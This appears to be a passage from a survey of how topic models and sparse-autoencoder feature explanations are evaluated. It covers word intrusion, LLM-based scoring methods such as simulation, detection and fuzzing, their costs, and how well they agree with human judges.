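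These students had training in the field, so unfamiliar words are a less likely explanation than they were for Hoyle's crowdworkers. Unequal difficulty doesn't explain the result. Prouteau and colleagues found that intruders were harder to spot when their meanings were close to those of the topic's words, but by this measure Top2Vec had some of the easier questions, and correcting for the difference didn't change the order of the models. Only five students answered each question, so the margins of error are wide, and the differences among the middle four models may mean little.

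Top2Vec may illustrate the problem with embeddings better than ETM does. It learns its embeddings from the same articles that the researchers used to count words for C_v. If a model groups words because they appear in similar contexts, its topics will do well on a score based on similar contexts, even if readers can't see what the words have in common.

### Human tests that disagree

These failures all arose when researchers relied on a measure for models and texts other than those they had validated it on. New human judgments for the new models and texts would show where the measure still works, but they would not resolve conflicts between human tests over which topics are good. Ratings and word intrusion, for example, ranked LDA and D-VAE in opposite orders, so no automatic score could match both.

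Ratings and the intrusion task also conflict on single topics, as Lau and colleagues had already found. People rated the financial abbreviations only 1.60, but 77% found the intruder, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. A D-VAE topic about death notices, with words such as condolences, mourns, heartfelt and board_of_directors, was rated 2.60, but only 23% found its intruder. Someone checking whether a topic has a recognisable theme would trust the rating here, while someone who wants every word to fit would trust the intrusion task.

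Prouteau and colleagues added a test of whether topics are distinct from one another. Students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. For the mixed sets, the researchers chose pairs of topics with similar meanings and printed one topic's words in bold so that students did not have to sort them. Top2Vec, the worst model on word intrusion, came first on this test, scoring 0.80 on a measure that combines precision and recall. These two results conflict less than those from ratings and intrusion, because a model's topics can be well separated even if each contains odd words. But agreement between the students was only fair. A researcher who had run just one of the two tests would have ranked Top2Vec either first or last, depending on the test.

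All these tests use lists of words, whereas people who work with topic models also read the documents. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test closer to this practice. A participant reads a topic's top fifteen words and seven of its documents, then names the category. The participant then reads seven more documents, rates how well each fits the category from 1 to 5, and ranks them by fit. The topic model ranks the same documents by how much of each it assigns to the topic, and a topic scores higher the more closely the two rankings match.

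On Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress, LDA agreed best with people. A 2021 neural model that uses text embeddings came second and BERTopic came last, tending to order documents in the reverse of people's order for several topics. *ProxAnn* covers only eight topics per model and collection, and it uses different texts from Prouteau's, so it doesn't refute BERTopic's success with the philosophy students. It suggests that a model can produce excellent words for a topic and still be poor at identifying which documents belong to it. Bhatia and colleagues had found in 2017 that word-level and document-level quality can differ.

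### Language models as judges

A language model might judge topics better than word counts do, since it can read a topic's words much as a person does. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same two tasks as Hoyle's crowdworkers, on the same 300 topics. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the human scores. The last column shows how well people agreed with each other, which serves as a ceiling.

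| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Word intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings came close to the ceiling, although the comparison favoured NPMI and C_v by using their best settings. On word intrusion, ChatGPT did no better than the older measures. It found 72.2% of the intruders, close to the 71.2% that people found, but it succeeded and failed on different topics from people. A language model can therefore be as accurate as people at a task and still be a poor guide to what people find easy.

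Whether ChatGPT judged words or documents also affected how well it could help choose the number of topics. Stammbach and colleagues fitted LDA with 20 to 400 topics and asked which number best reproduced categories that people had already assigned to the documents. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists did not help find this number. For the Congressional bills, the ratings pointed to 100 topics, but 20 matched the existing categories best. A second method did find 20. ChatGPT gave a name to each of the ten most typical documents in a topic, and the researchers looked for the model whose topics got the most uniform names.

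In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) evaluate topic words and documents together. For each document, they combine the topic model's topic proportions with its topics to get the ten most probable words. A language model then reads the document and suggests five keywords, and the score depends on how well the two lists match. In the simplest version, the score is the number of shared words divided by the total length of the lists.

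One of their documents is a question about formatting magneto-optical discs. The language model's keywords were formatting, magneto-optical, driver, disc and incompatible. A neural topic model had "driver" and "disc" among its ten words, for a score of 2/15, or 0.13. LDA's words included disk, drive, floppy and controller, which suit the document well, but none exactly matched a keyword, so its score was 0. Other versions of the score give credit for synonyms or similar meanings.

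Yang and colleagues compared their method with people by using news articles for which people had already chosen keywords. They scored LDA once against those keywords and once against the language model's, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.68. This shows that a language model can stand in fairly well for people who pick keywords, but not that people would prefer the higher-scoring model's topics. Recent neural models scored little better than LDA by this method, which fits people's judgments of documents in *ProxAnn*.

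*ProxAnn* also gave its document test to six language models and measured how often a language model's answers were at least as close to the group's as a randomly chosen person's, allowing the language model a small margin. For single documents, the larger language models did at least as well as a person more than half the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the six, did so for only 22% of the fit ratings on Wikipedia.

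Coherence scores are meant to rank topics from best to worst, and this proved harder. *ProxAnn* measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. NPMI's τ with the human ranking was between −0.18 and 0.01, so it was no use for ranking topics. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the best language models, reached 0.48 on Wikipedia and 0.22 on the bills when the ranking came from the fit ratings. A single person, compared with the average of the others, reached 0.41 and 0.09.

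A language model can thus replace one annotator in this test, but on the bills a single annotator is nearly useless for judging which topics are better. Using several annotators overcomes this, and their disagreements are informative, because a topic that different readers name differently is often too broad or has several themes. *ProxAnn* ran each language model five times and averaged the answers, but acknowledges that the result still stands in for only one annotator and leaves out the disagreement among several.

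## How a language model scores an explanation

A program can compute a topic's coherence from just the topic's top words and a reference corpus. Automated interpretability scores also require a language model to act as the scorer. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Other researchers have since adapted it to SAE features and replaced the prediction task with tasks that need less computation.

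### One feature from start to finish

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a feature that activates on phrases such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility".

They first run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, in batches of 256, and record where each feature's activation is above zero. For many features, this is barely enough text. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, an average of 30% of features per layer activated fewer than 200 times, and 15% never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%. The choice of text therefore affects which features can be explained.

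For each feature, they then choose 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, mark the active tokens, and list each activation's strength after the passage. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the passages and summarises what they have in common. For the example feature, it wrote that the active tokens are prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". If a feature depends on more than 32 tokens of text, the explainer will probably miss the pattern.

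The scorer gets this sentence and some new passages, only some of which activate the feature. It isn't given the activations. In the simplest task, it answers 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the rest. A passage containing "frozen pizzas, snacks" should get a 0, since nothing in it returns or reverses. A program then calculates the score by comparing the answers with the recorded activations.

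This procedure and word intrusion are both forms of forward simulation. In both, the model under study determines the correct answers, meaning which word is the intruder or which passages are active. If the reader can't find a theme, the score is low, however well the model fits its data. The procedure has less in common with held-out likelihood, which a program can compute without anyone reading the topics.

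People doing word intrusion see the topic's own words, but the scorer gets only a sentence that another model wrote about the feature. A low score may therefore mean that the feature has no simple theme, that the sentence failed to describe its theme, or that the scorer misinterpreted the sentence.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the explanations. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses their data, reports that the five strongest passages worked best. Adding more passages hardly helped, and including weaker activations lowered the scores.

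In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token of a new passage, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the actual activations $a_t$ over all tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. Suppose the return-and-reversal feature has these activations on an invented six-token sentence, and the scorer makes these predictions:

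| | We | soon | went | back | to | camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 3. The numerator is 80, and the sums of squares are 110 for the predictions and 80 for the activations. The score is 80/√8,800, or about 0.85.

A scorer that predicted 10 for "back" and 0 for everything else would score higher, at 0.98, even though it missed the weak activation on "went". A scorer that predicted 10 for "went" and 0 for everything else would score exactly 0, although "went" is only one token away from the peak. The simulation score therefore depends heavily on finding the most active tokens and much less on predicting weak activations correctly.

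The correlation is calculated over several passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the test set for GPT-2's neurons as ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Random passages alone would often contain no activation to predict, but this mix leaves most of the weaker activations untested.

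Bills and colleagues also tested explanations more directly with ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead because it took less compute and was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score.

### What the scores showed about GPT-2

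Most of the explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 across all 307,200 neurons, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. OpenAI's summary of the research reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. A score that high means that, "according to GPT-4", the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones.

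Scores tended to be lower for neurons in later layers. They also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues explained neurons in larger models. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

Explanations written by human contractors were better than GPT-4's but also scored low, so GPT-4's weakness as an explainer can't be the main problem. Using GPT-4 as the scorer may have contributed, since it was still worse than people at simulating neurons. The neurons are another likely cause, because no short description fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

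Scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its own explanation and revised it after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores were also higher on average with more capable explainers, and when the models being explained were trained with different activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output).

OpenAI lists several limits of the method. A neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description, or it may represent a concept that people have no word for. The explanations also cover only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Because a high score reflects a correlation in one kind of text, the same explanation could fail badly on other kinds. The procedure also needed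 a lot of computing power.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly separate text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. A feature is inactive almost everywhere, so knowing where it is active at all accounts for most of the variation in its activations. The score of 0.98 in the example above came from predicting only where the feature was active.

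In detection, the scorer sees an explanation and five unmarked passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. EleutherAI's first version of the method, from July 2024, reports balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages marked 1}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages marked 0}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

A scorer that recognises 80% of the activating passages and rejects 90% of the inactive ones gets a balanced accuracy of 0.85. That version used 50 activating and 20 inactive passages per feature, so marking every passage as activating would have given a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, which makes plain and balanced accuracy equal. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count as much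 as strong ones.

Detection doesn't require the scorer to identify which token is responsible. The sentence about going back to camp would earn full credit even if the scorer attributed the activation to "went". It can also be unclear whether a passage fits an explanation. Paulo and colleagues' scorer prompt includes a worked example about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answers accept a passage about a tackle and a guard but reject one about a defensive end.

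Fuzzing tests whether an explanation fits the specific tokens that activate a feature. Each passage has some tokens between markers, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In a correct example, the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. To make a wrong one, EleutherAI marked randomly chosen inactive tokens, matching the average number of marked tokens. The camp sentence should get a 1 when "back" is marked and a 0 when "camp" is marked. The score is again the share of correct answers.

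EleutherAI found in 2024 that its scorer "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though random tokens should be easy to reject. It suspected that the task was too hard for the model. Paulo and colleagues later reported better results. For the 131,000-feature Gemma SAE, the median fuzzing score was 0.76, compared with 0.51 when they paired features with random explanations. The medians for detection were 0.74 and 0.51.

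On these tasks, features scored much higher than neurons. The SAE with 262,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B had a median detection score of 0.83, while the model's neurons reached only 0.53, even when Paulo and colleagues counted just the 32 most active neurons on each token. The low scores in GPT-2 were therefore probably due in part to explaining neurons rather than features.

On the new tasks, one person's explanations of 100 features scored almost the same as Llama's, with medians of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The person's explanations did better on simulation, scoring 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama's.

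Neither detection nor fuzzing tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature activates. Zhang and Wang demonstrate this in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) with 80 artificial features. For each feature, they compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation, so that both predicted the same active passages. The correct explanation scored higher for at most 22 features with yes-or-no scoring, and for 67 when the scorer predicted activation strength on a fixed scale.

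In the paper's own method, DAME, the scorer puts three passages with low, medium and high activation in order, and only a perfect ordering counts. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. The test isolates the difference that DAME measures, so it is weak evidence of how DAME compares on other kinds of error. For real features from more than 600 SAEs, the scorer found the right order a little over 60% of the time, compared with one time in six for guessing.

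### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores in which the language model doesn't answer questions. For surprisal scoring, a model calculates how probable a passage **x** is after the explanation **z**, and how probable it is after a fixed sentence **z̃**, "Various unrelated sentences". The information value of the explanation for that passage is

$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{z}})$$

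If a passage's log probability is −60 with the explanation and −64 without it, the difference is 4, so the explanation makes the passage about 55 times more probable. A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages, so the score is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by this difference.

This score is calculated from likelihoods. It measures how much a readable sentence helps a separate model predict text, whereas a topic model's held-out likelihood measures how well the topic model itself predicts it.

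Embedding scoring is simpler. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the vectors measures how close the two texts are in meaning. The score is the AUROC of these similarities. This method suits features that follow the subject of a passage, but not those that depend on a small grammatical detail.

The five scores often disagree. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but simulation and detection correlated at only 0.44. Surprisal correlated strongly with embedding scores (0.79) but hardly at all with simulation (0.15). Scores that depend on finding tokens therefore rank explanations differently from scores that depend on recognising passages.

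Individual features show why:

- One explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could confirm that the marked verbs were of this kind, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in nearly all text.
- A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to confirm that marked tokens belong to a link, but hard to say which parts of the link are active.
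- A feature for logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus". Its embedding score was 0.43, since a sentence about installation costs that happens to contain "plus" doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.
- An explanation about verbs and other words of movement or progression had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04. Most activating passages did mention movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words.

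Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that an explanation identifies the right kind of word but not the right context.

### Purity and related measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a set of measures for comparing features with their descriptions. Its scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly), instead of predicting activations. The program discards the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by how strongly they activate the feature, and checks whether the passages rated 2 come first.

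Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1}) \, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of passages above activation threshold *j* that fit the description, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages that are above that threshold. Suppose four passages, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, are fitting, unrelated, fitting and unrelated. The first fitting passage raises *r* from 0 to 0.5, with *p* equal to 1. The second raises *r* to 1, with *p* equal to 2/3 because two of the top three passages fit. Purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

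Precision and recall here measure how well the feature detects the concept, not the quality of the explanation. Low purity means that unrelated text also activates the feature strongly, for example because the feature has several meanings and the description covers only one.

The same ratings give a second measure, responsiveness, which is based on pairs of one fitting and one unrelated passage. Responsiveness is the absolute value of 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in which the fitting passage has the stronger activation. In the example, this is true of three of the four pairs, so p is 0.75 and responsiveness is 0.5.

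For a third measure, clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the program checks whether they activate the feature more than random text does. One feature in *FADE* activates on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because strongly activating passages contain the word. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will rarely produce the idiom. EleutherAI had tried a similar test on 300 explanations in 2024 and found that a significant fraction led to no activating text.

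Puri and colleagues found that descriptions with high simulation scores can have low purity. They took existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. Clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher in this group than in the whole sample, and purity was lower. The explainer that produced these descriptions had been trained on descriptions that scored well on simulation, so the gap may be smaller for other explainers.

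All three measures rely on a language model to judge or write text. GPT-4o mini, the usual scorer in *FADE*, gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2. The two models agreed on only 45% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 1, which is a good reason to leave out these partial matches.

### The SAEBench score

Researchers who compare whole SAEs often use the score from *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). This score is a small version of detection, with GPT-4o mini as the scorer and 1,000 features from each SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the steps in detail.

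For each feature, the program cuts out windows of 21 tokens. Twelve are centred on the feature's strongest activations. Another seven come from its remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The explainer receives ten of the twelve strongest windows and five of the seven others, with the active tokens marked. The scorer receives the remaining fourteen windows, unmarked and shuffled, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the feature. A window counts as active if the feature's activation on any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum. The score is the scorer's accuracy, the share of the fourteen windows it classifies correctly.

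Most features rarely activate, so the ten random windows will usually all be inactive. A scorer that lists no windows then gets 10/14, or 0.71, without using the explanation. One that lists two of the four active windows and no inactive ones gets 0.86. A SAEBench score of 0.71 may be no better than a balanced detection score of 0.5, so the two scales can't be compared directly.

With so few windows, a single feature's score is also coarse, since each answer changes it by 0.07. Averaging over 1,000 features gives a much steadier score for a whole SAE. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability often fails to distinguish between types of SAE and may miss insights that researchers get from examining features by hand.

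### What scoring costs

Detection and fuzzing have become common partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
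| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation gets its predictions from the probabilities the scorer gives to the tokens in its prompt. Companies selling access to the best closed models didn't provide these probabilities, so researchers using those models had to pay for the token-by-token form. Embedding scores cost only about $50 per 100,000 features.

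A cheaper scorer may also give different results. For the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with either Llama 70B or Claude as the scorer, but 0.70 with the much smaller Llama 8B. The median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude and 0.29 with Llama 70B. Two studies that use different scorers can therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

Scoring explanations for the nearly 12 million live features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would cost about $70,000 at these prices using detection with Llama 70B, and about $430,000 using the cheaper form of simulation.

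## How the scores have been checked against people

Researchers have compared automated interpretability scores with human judgments several times since 2023, mostly in small studies in papers mainly about other topics. The results are fairly encouraging, but the studies test different kinds of agreement.

Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations while making no sense to people. Atkinson and Feucht call this possibility steganography, the practice of hiding a message in innocent-looking text. To test for it, Bills and colleagues had contractors evaluate explanations. The contractors preferred the ones that scored well, so high scores were not simply going to gibberish. But people can often tell which of two explanations is better even if neither would help much in predicting the neuron, and most of the explanations of GPT-2's neurons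 were poor.

### Grading explanations against passages

Paulo and colleagues asked people to compare 81 explanations with 700 passages. For each passage, a person chose one of four grades: the explanation was unrelated to the text, vaguely related to it, present in it but incomplete, or a description of the active tokens. An explanation's human score was its average grade over at least five passages. The table shows how closely each automated score followed the human scores.

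| Automated score | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal and embedding scores are clearly poor substitutes for these grades. The order of the top three scores (fuzzing, simulation and detection) is less certain. With 81 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for fuzzing runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the values for the other two. The grading task also favours fuzzing, because the top grade is for explanations that describe the active tokens, which is what a fuzzing scorer checks. If people had judged whole passages, detection might have come first.

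A correlation of 0.69 is much higher than the 0.17 to 0.48 that Hoyle and colleagues found for NPMI. But it is about the same as the 0.64 to 0.74 that Lau and colleagues found for NPMI on single topics, before researchers applied it to new kinds of model. The scorer's share of the remaining disagreement depends on how well two people would agree on the same grades. For topic ratings, that agreement, which limits how well a scorer can match people, was only about 0.65.

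### Finding the passage that does not belong

A low score can come from a bad explanation as well as from an unclear feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the explanation by adapting word intrusion to passages. Each question shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and have their active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one, and has about the same number of tokens marked at random. For the return-and-reversal feature, the marked words might be "retreat", "circle back", "return" and "go back" in the four passages, and "pizzas" in the intruder.

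All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which the program chooses at random. The test therefore covers weak activations as well as strong ones. A feature's score is the share of intruders that the judge finds.

The two researchers used SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and did the human part of the test themselves. Over 56 features, they found 65% of the intruders, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest activations, they found 78%. They found more than 80% of the intruders for a third of the features, and less than 30% for about one in seven.

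Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85 (Spearman). This is the strongest agreement in any of these studies and far above the 0.36 that ChatGPT reached on word intrusion for topics. Part of the difference is probably that it is easier to agree about units that differ a lot. The features ranged from nearly uninterpretable to nearly perfect, whereas Hoyle and colleagues had chosen topic models for their high coherence.

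Two people also labelled a smaller set of 40 features. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five questions.

People usually found features more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose call this good news, since it suggests that language models don't succeed by finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. Someone who relied on Claude's scores would therefore more often reject a feature that people understand than accept one that they don't. The human advantage may be slightly inflated, because the human raters knew SAEs well and had designed the test. They could also remember earlier questions about the same feature, whereas Claude started afresh with each question, although Paulo and Belrose mixed the features to reduce this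 effect.

Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its Pearson correlation with people was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for Claude. A method that needs even less compute, which checks whether a small embedding model places the activating passages close together, had a correlation of 0.48. A result validated with Claude therefore doesn't necessarily apply to smaller scorers.

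### Why a 97% match can give a correlation of 0.74

The three annotators in *C2R*, who were recruited from a university and had high-school-level English, went through the whole scoring procedure themselves. For each of 30 features, they read passages that activate the feature, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. A language model also explained the features, and GPT-5-mini made predictions from those explanations.

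| Annotator | Same answer as GPT-5-mini | Different answers out of 450 | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

The high match rate probably doesn't come from nearly all the passages being inactive, which would make agreement by chance likely. *C2R* prints a sample question about a feature for round shapes, and about a third of its passages describe something round. Two judges who each picked a third of the passages at random would agree on only about 56% of them.

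The correlation is lower because it compares the scores of features rather than the answers to single questions. It is high only if the features that score well with one judge also score well with the other, which is hard to establish when nearly all features score well. Suppose GPT-5-mini classifies 15, 15, 14, 14 and 13 out of 15 passages correctly for five features, and a person classifies 15, 14, 14, 15 and 13 correctly. If their answers differed on only two of the 75 passages, they agreed on 97.3% of them, but the correlation between their scores is 0.64.

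If the features varied more, GPT-5-mini might get 15, 13, 11, 9 and 7 passages right and the person 15, 12, 11, 10 and 7. They could again differ on just two passages, but the correlation would be 0.98.

The match rate is the better guide to whether GPT-5-mini can replace a person in predicting activations, but a researcher who wants to know which features are clearer needs the correlation. Even a good correlation over 30 features isn't enough to compare types of SAE, because four of the five types in *C2R* have average scores between 0.912 and 0.924, and the user study can't show that people would notice such small differences. GPT-5's scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, but two models from the same company could easily make the same mistakes.

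Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, also report high agreement between people and GPT-4o. Both used the same instructions to rate 100 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). Their ratings were identical for 91% of the features and within one point for 98%. The 91% is good, but less impressive than it looks, because most of the ratings were probably high. The features had already passed a filter for strong and repeated activation, and GPT-4o's average ratings in the main comparison were above 4 for the better SAEs. Two judges rating at random would agree half the time if they used only 4 and 5, in equal numbers, compared with a fifth of the time if they spread their ratings evenly over the whole scale.

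Zeng and colleagues also sorted the features into four types, such as features for a single word or for a concept that many words can express. People put 42% of the features in the concept group, and GPT-4o put 38% there, but they may have chosen different features.

### Clinicians and medical features

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested whether people can use an explanation written by a language model to predict a feature, which none of the figures above show. They used an SAE for medical search, whose features describe whole queries and documents. One explanation, for example, is about bone tissue, bone regeneration and bone cells.

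Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that employs Bouchacourt and Brison, judged 30 features. For each feature, they read the explanation and one passage, then rated how likely the passage was to activate the feature, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). Their average ratings correlated with the real activations at 0.81 and had an AUROC of 0.92. Treated as yes-or-no predictions, the averages were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the passage activated the feature but the clinicians' average rating predicted that it would not.

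People with suitable training can therefore use at least some model-written explanations. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is not evidence about ordinary features. They used only one passage per feature, which is too few to tell good explanations from bad ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 90% success rate is about 74% to 97%.

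The automated scorer, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.44 with the real activations. This isn't directly comparable to the clinicians' 0.81. The scorer's figure covers all the scored features and comes from a single model's answers, while the clinicians' figure covers selected features and averages five people's answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. The 0.81 also measures agreement with the real activations, whereas the correlations in the other studies measure agreement with the scorer.

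### How strong the human evidence is

| Study | Judges | Features | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Contractors | GPT-2 neurons | Evaluate explanations | Preferred explanations with higher scores |
| Paulo and colleagues | Human evaluators | 81 | Grade explanations against passages | 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.32 to 0.60 with other scores |
| Paulo and Belrose | The researchers | 56 | Find the intruding passage | 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
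| *C2R* | Three people from a university | 30 | Explain features and predict activations | 97.3% same answers as GPT-5-mini, correlation 0.74 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Human annotators | 100, filtered | Rate features from 1 to 5 | 91% same ratings as GPT-4o |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Five clinicians | 30 of the 60 best | Predict activations from explanations | 0.81 with real activations |

Hoyle and colleagues used at least fifteen crowdworkers for each of 300 topics. No SAE study in the table covers half as many features. *C2R* had three judges and the medical study had five, and the best correlation comes from a test whose designers were also its judges. Paulo and Belrose, though, collected 10 to 20 human answers for a typical feature, so chance errors in a feature's score are about as small as they would be with fifteen workers answering once each. But their study can't measure how much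 people differ from one another.

Some other studies used more judges, or more independent ones, but did not compare their judgments of each feature with an automated score:

- In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and features did significantly better. The study acknowledges that its choice of annotators influenced the results.
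- Five raters judged features from 81 SAEs for *Jumping Ahead* (2024), without knowing which of three types of SAE each feature came from. They saw weak activations as well as strong ones, and found the three types about equally interpretable.
- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports ratings from 16 students who had no specialised knowledge of the field. The researchers had first rated the image features themselves, and recruited the students to reduce their own bias.

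The crowdworkers preferred features to neurons, which matches the wide gap that Paulo and colleagues found in detection scores. The scores can therefore be trusted to show a difference this large. There is much less evidence that they can correctly rank two good SAEs, or two features of the same SAE.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) calculated how much human data a reliable comparison would need for neurons in image models. With three raters and 180 images per neuron, estimates of the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's activations would still be off by 20 to 25% on average. That much data costs about $2.20 per explanation, or $660 for 300 explanations, so cost alone is a weak excuse for the small samples in the SAE studies, even if passages take longer to judge than images.

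Finding suitable people may be the harder problem. *DECODE* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing faulty explanations and tests it in case studies with three interpretability researchers, because a controlled study would have needed more people with the right knowledge. The plausibility study in *From Input to Output* relied on two researchers with SAE experience. Agreement with experts is a suitable test if experts will use the explanations, but experts may understand a feature that other readers find unclear, as a mycologist would with the topic about spores and hyphae.

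### Agreement without understanding

Two judges can agree because they use the same shortcut. In the passage test, the intruder's marks fall on random tokens, while the marks in the other passages fall on the tokens that activate the feature. If the feature activates on a single word, that word is marked in four passages but not in the fifth. A person and Claude could both find the intruder by noticing this, without knowing whether the feature depends on the word's meaning or on the surrounding text. Their scores would agree closely, but this would not show that either understood the feature.

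In another experiment by Paulo and Belrose, all five passages activated the feature, but one, the intruder, came from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature represented a concept that comes in degrees, a judge who understood it should notice a strong example among weak ones as easily as a weak example among strong ones. Llama 3.1 70B found up to 51% of the intruders when the other four passages had the strongest activations. When the other four had weak activations, it never did better than guessing, and it found only about 13% of the intruders with strong activations. A feature can therefore score well on the original test even if the judge doesn't know what makes it activate strongly.

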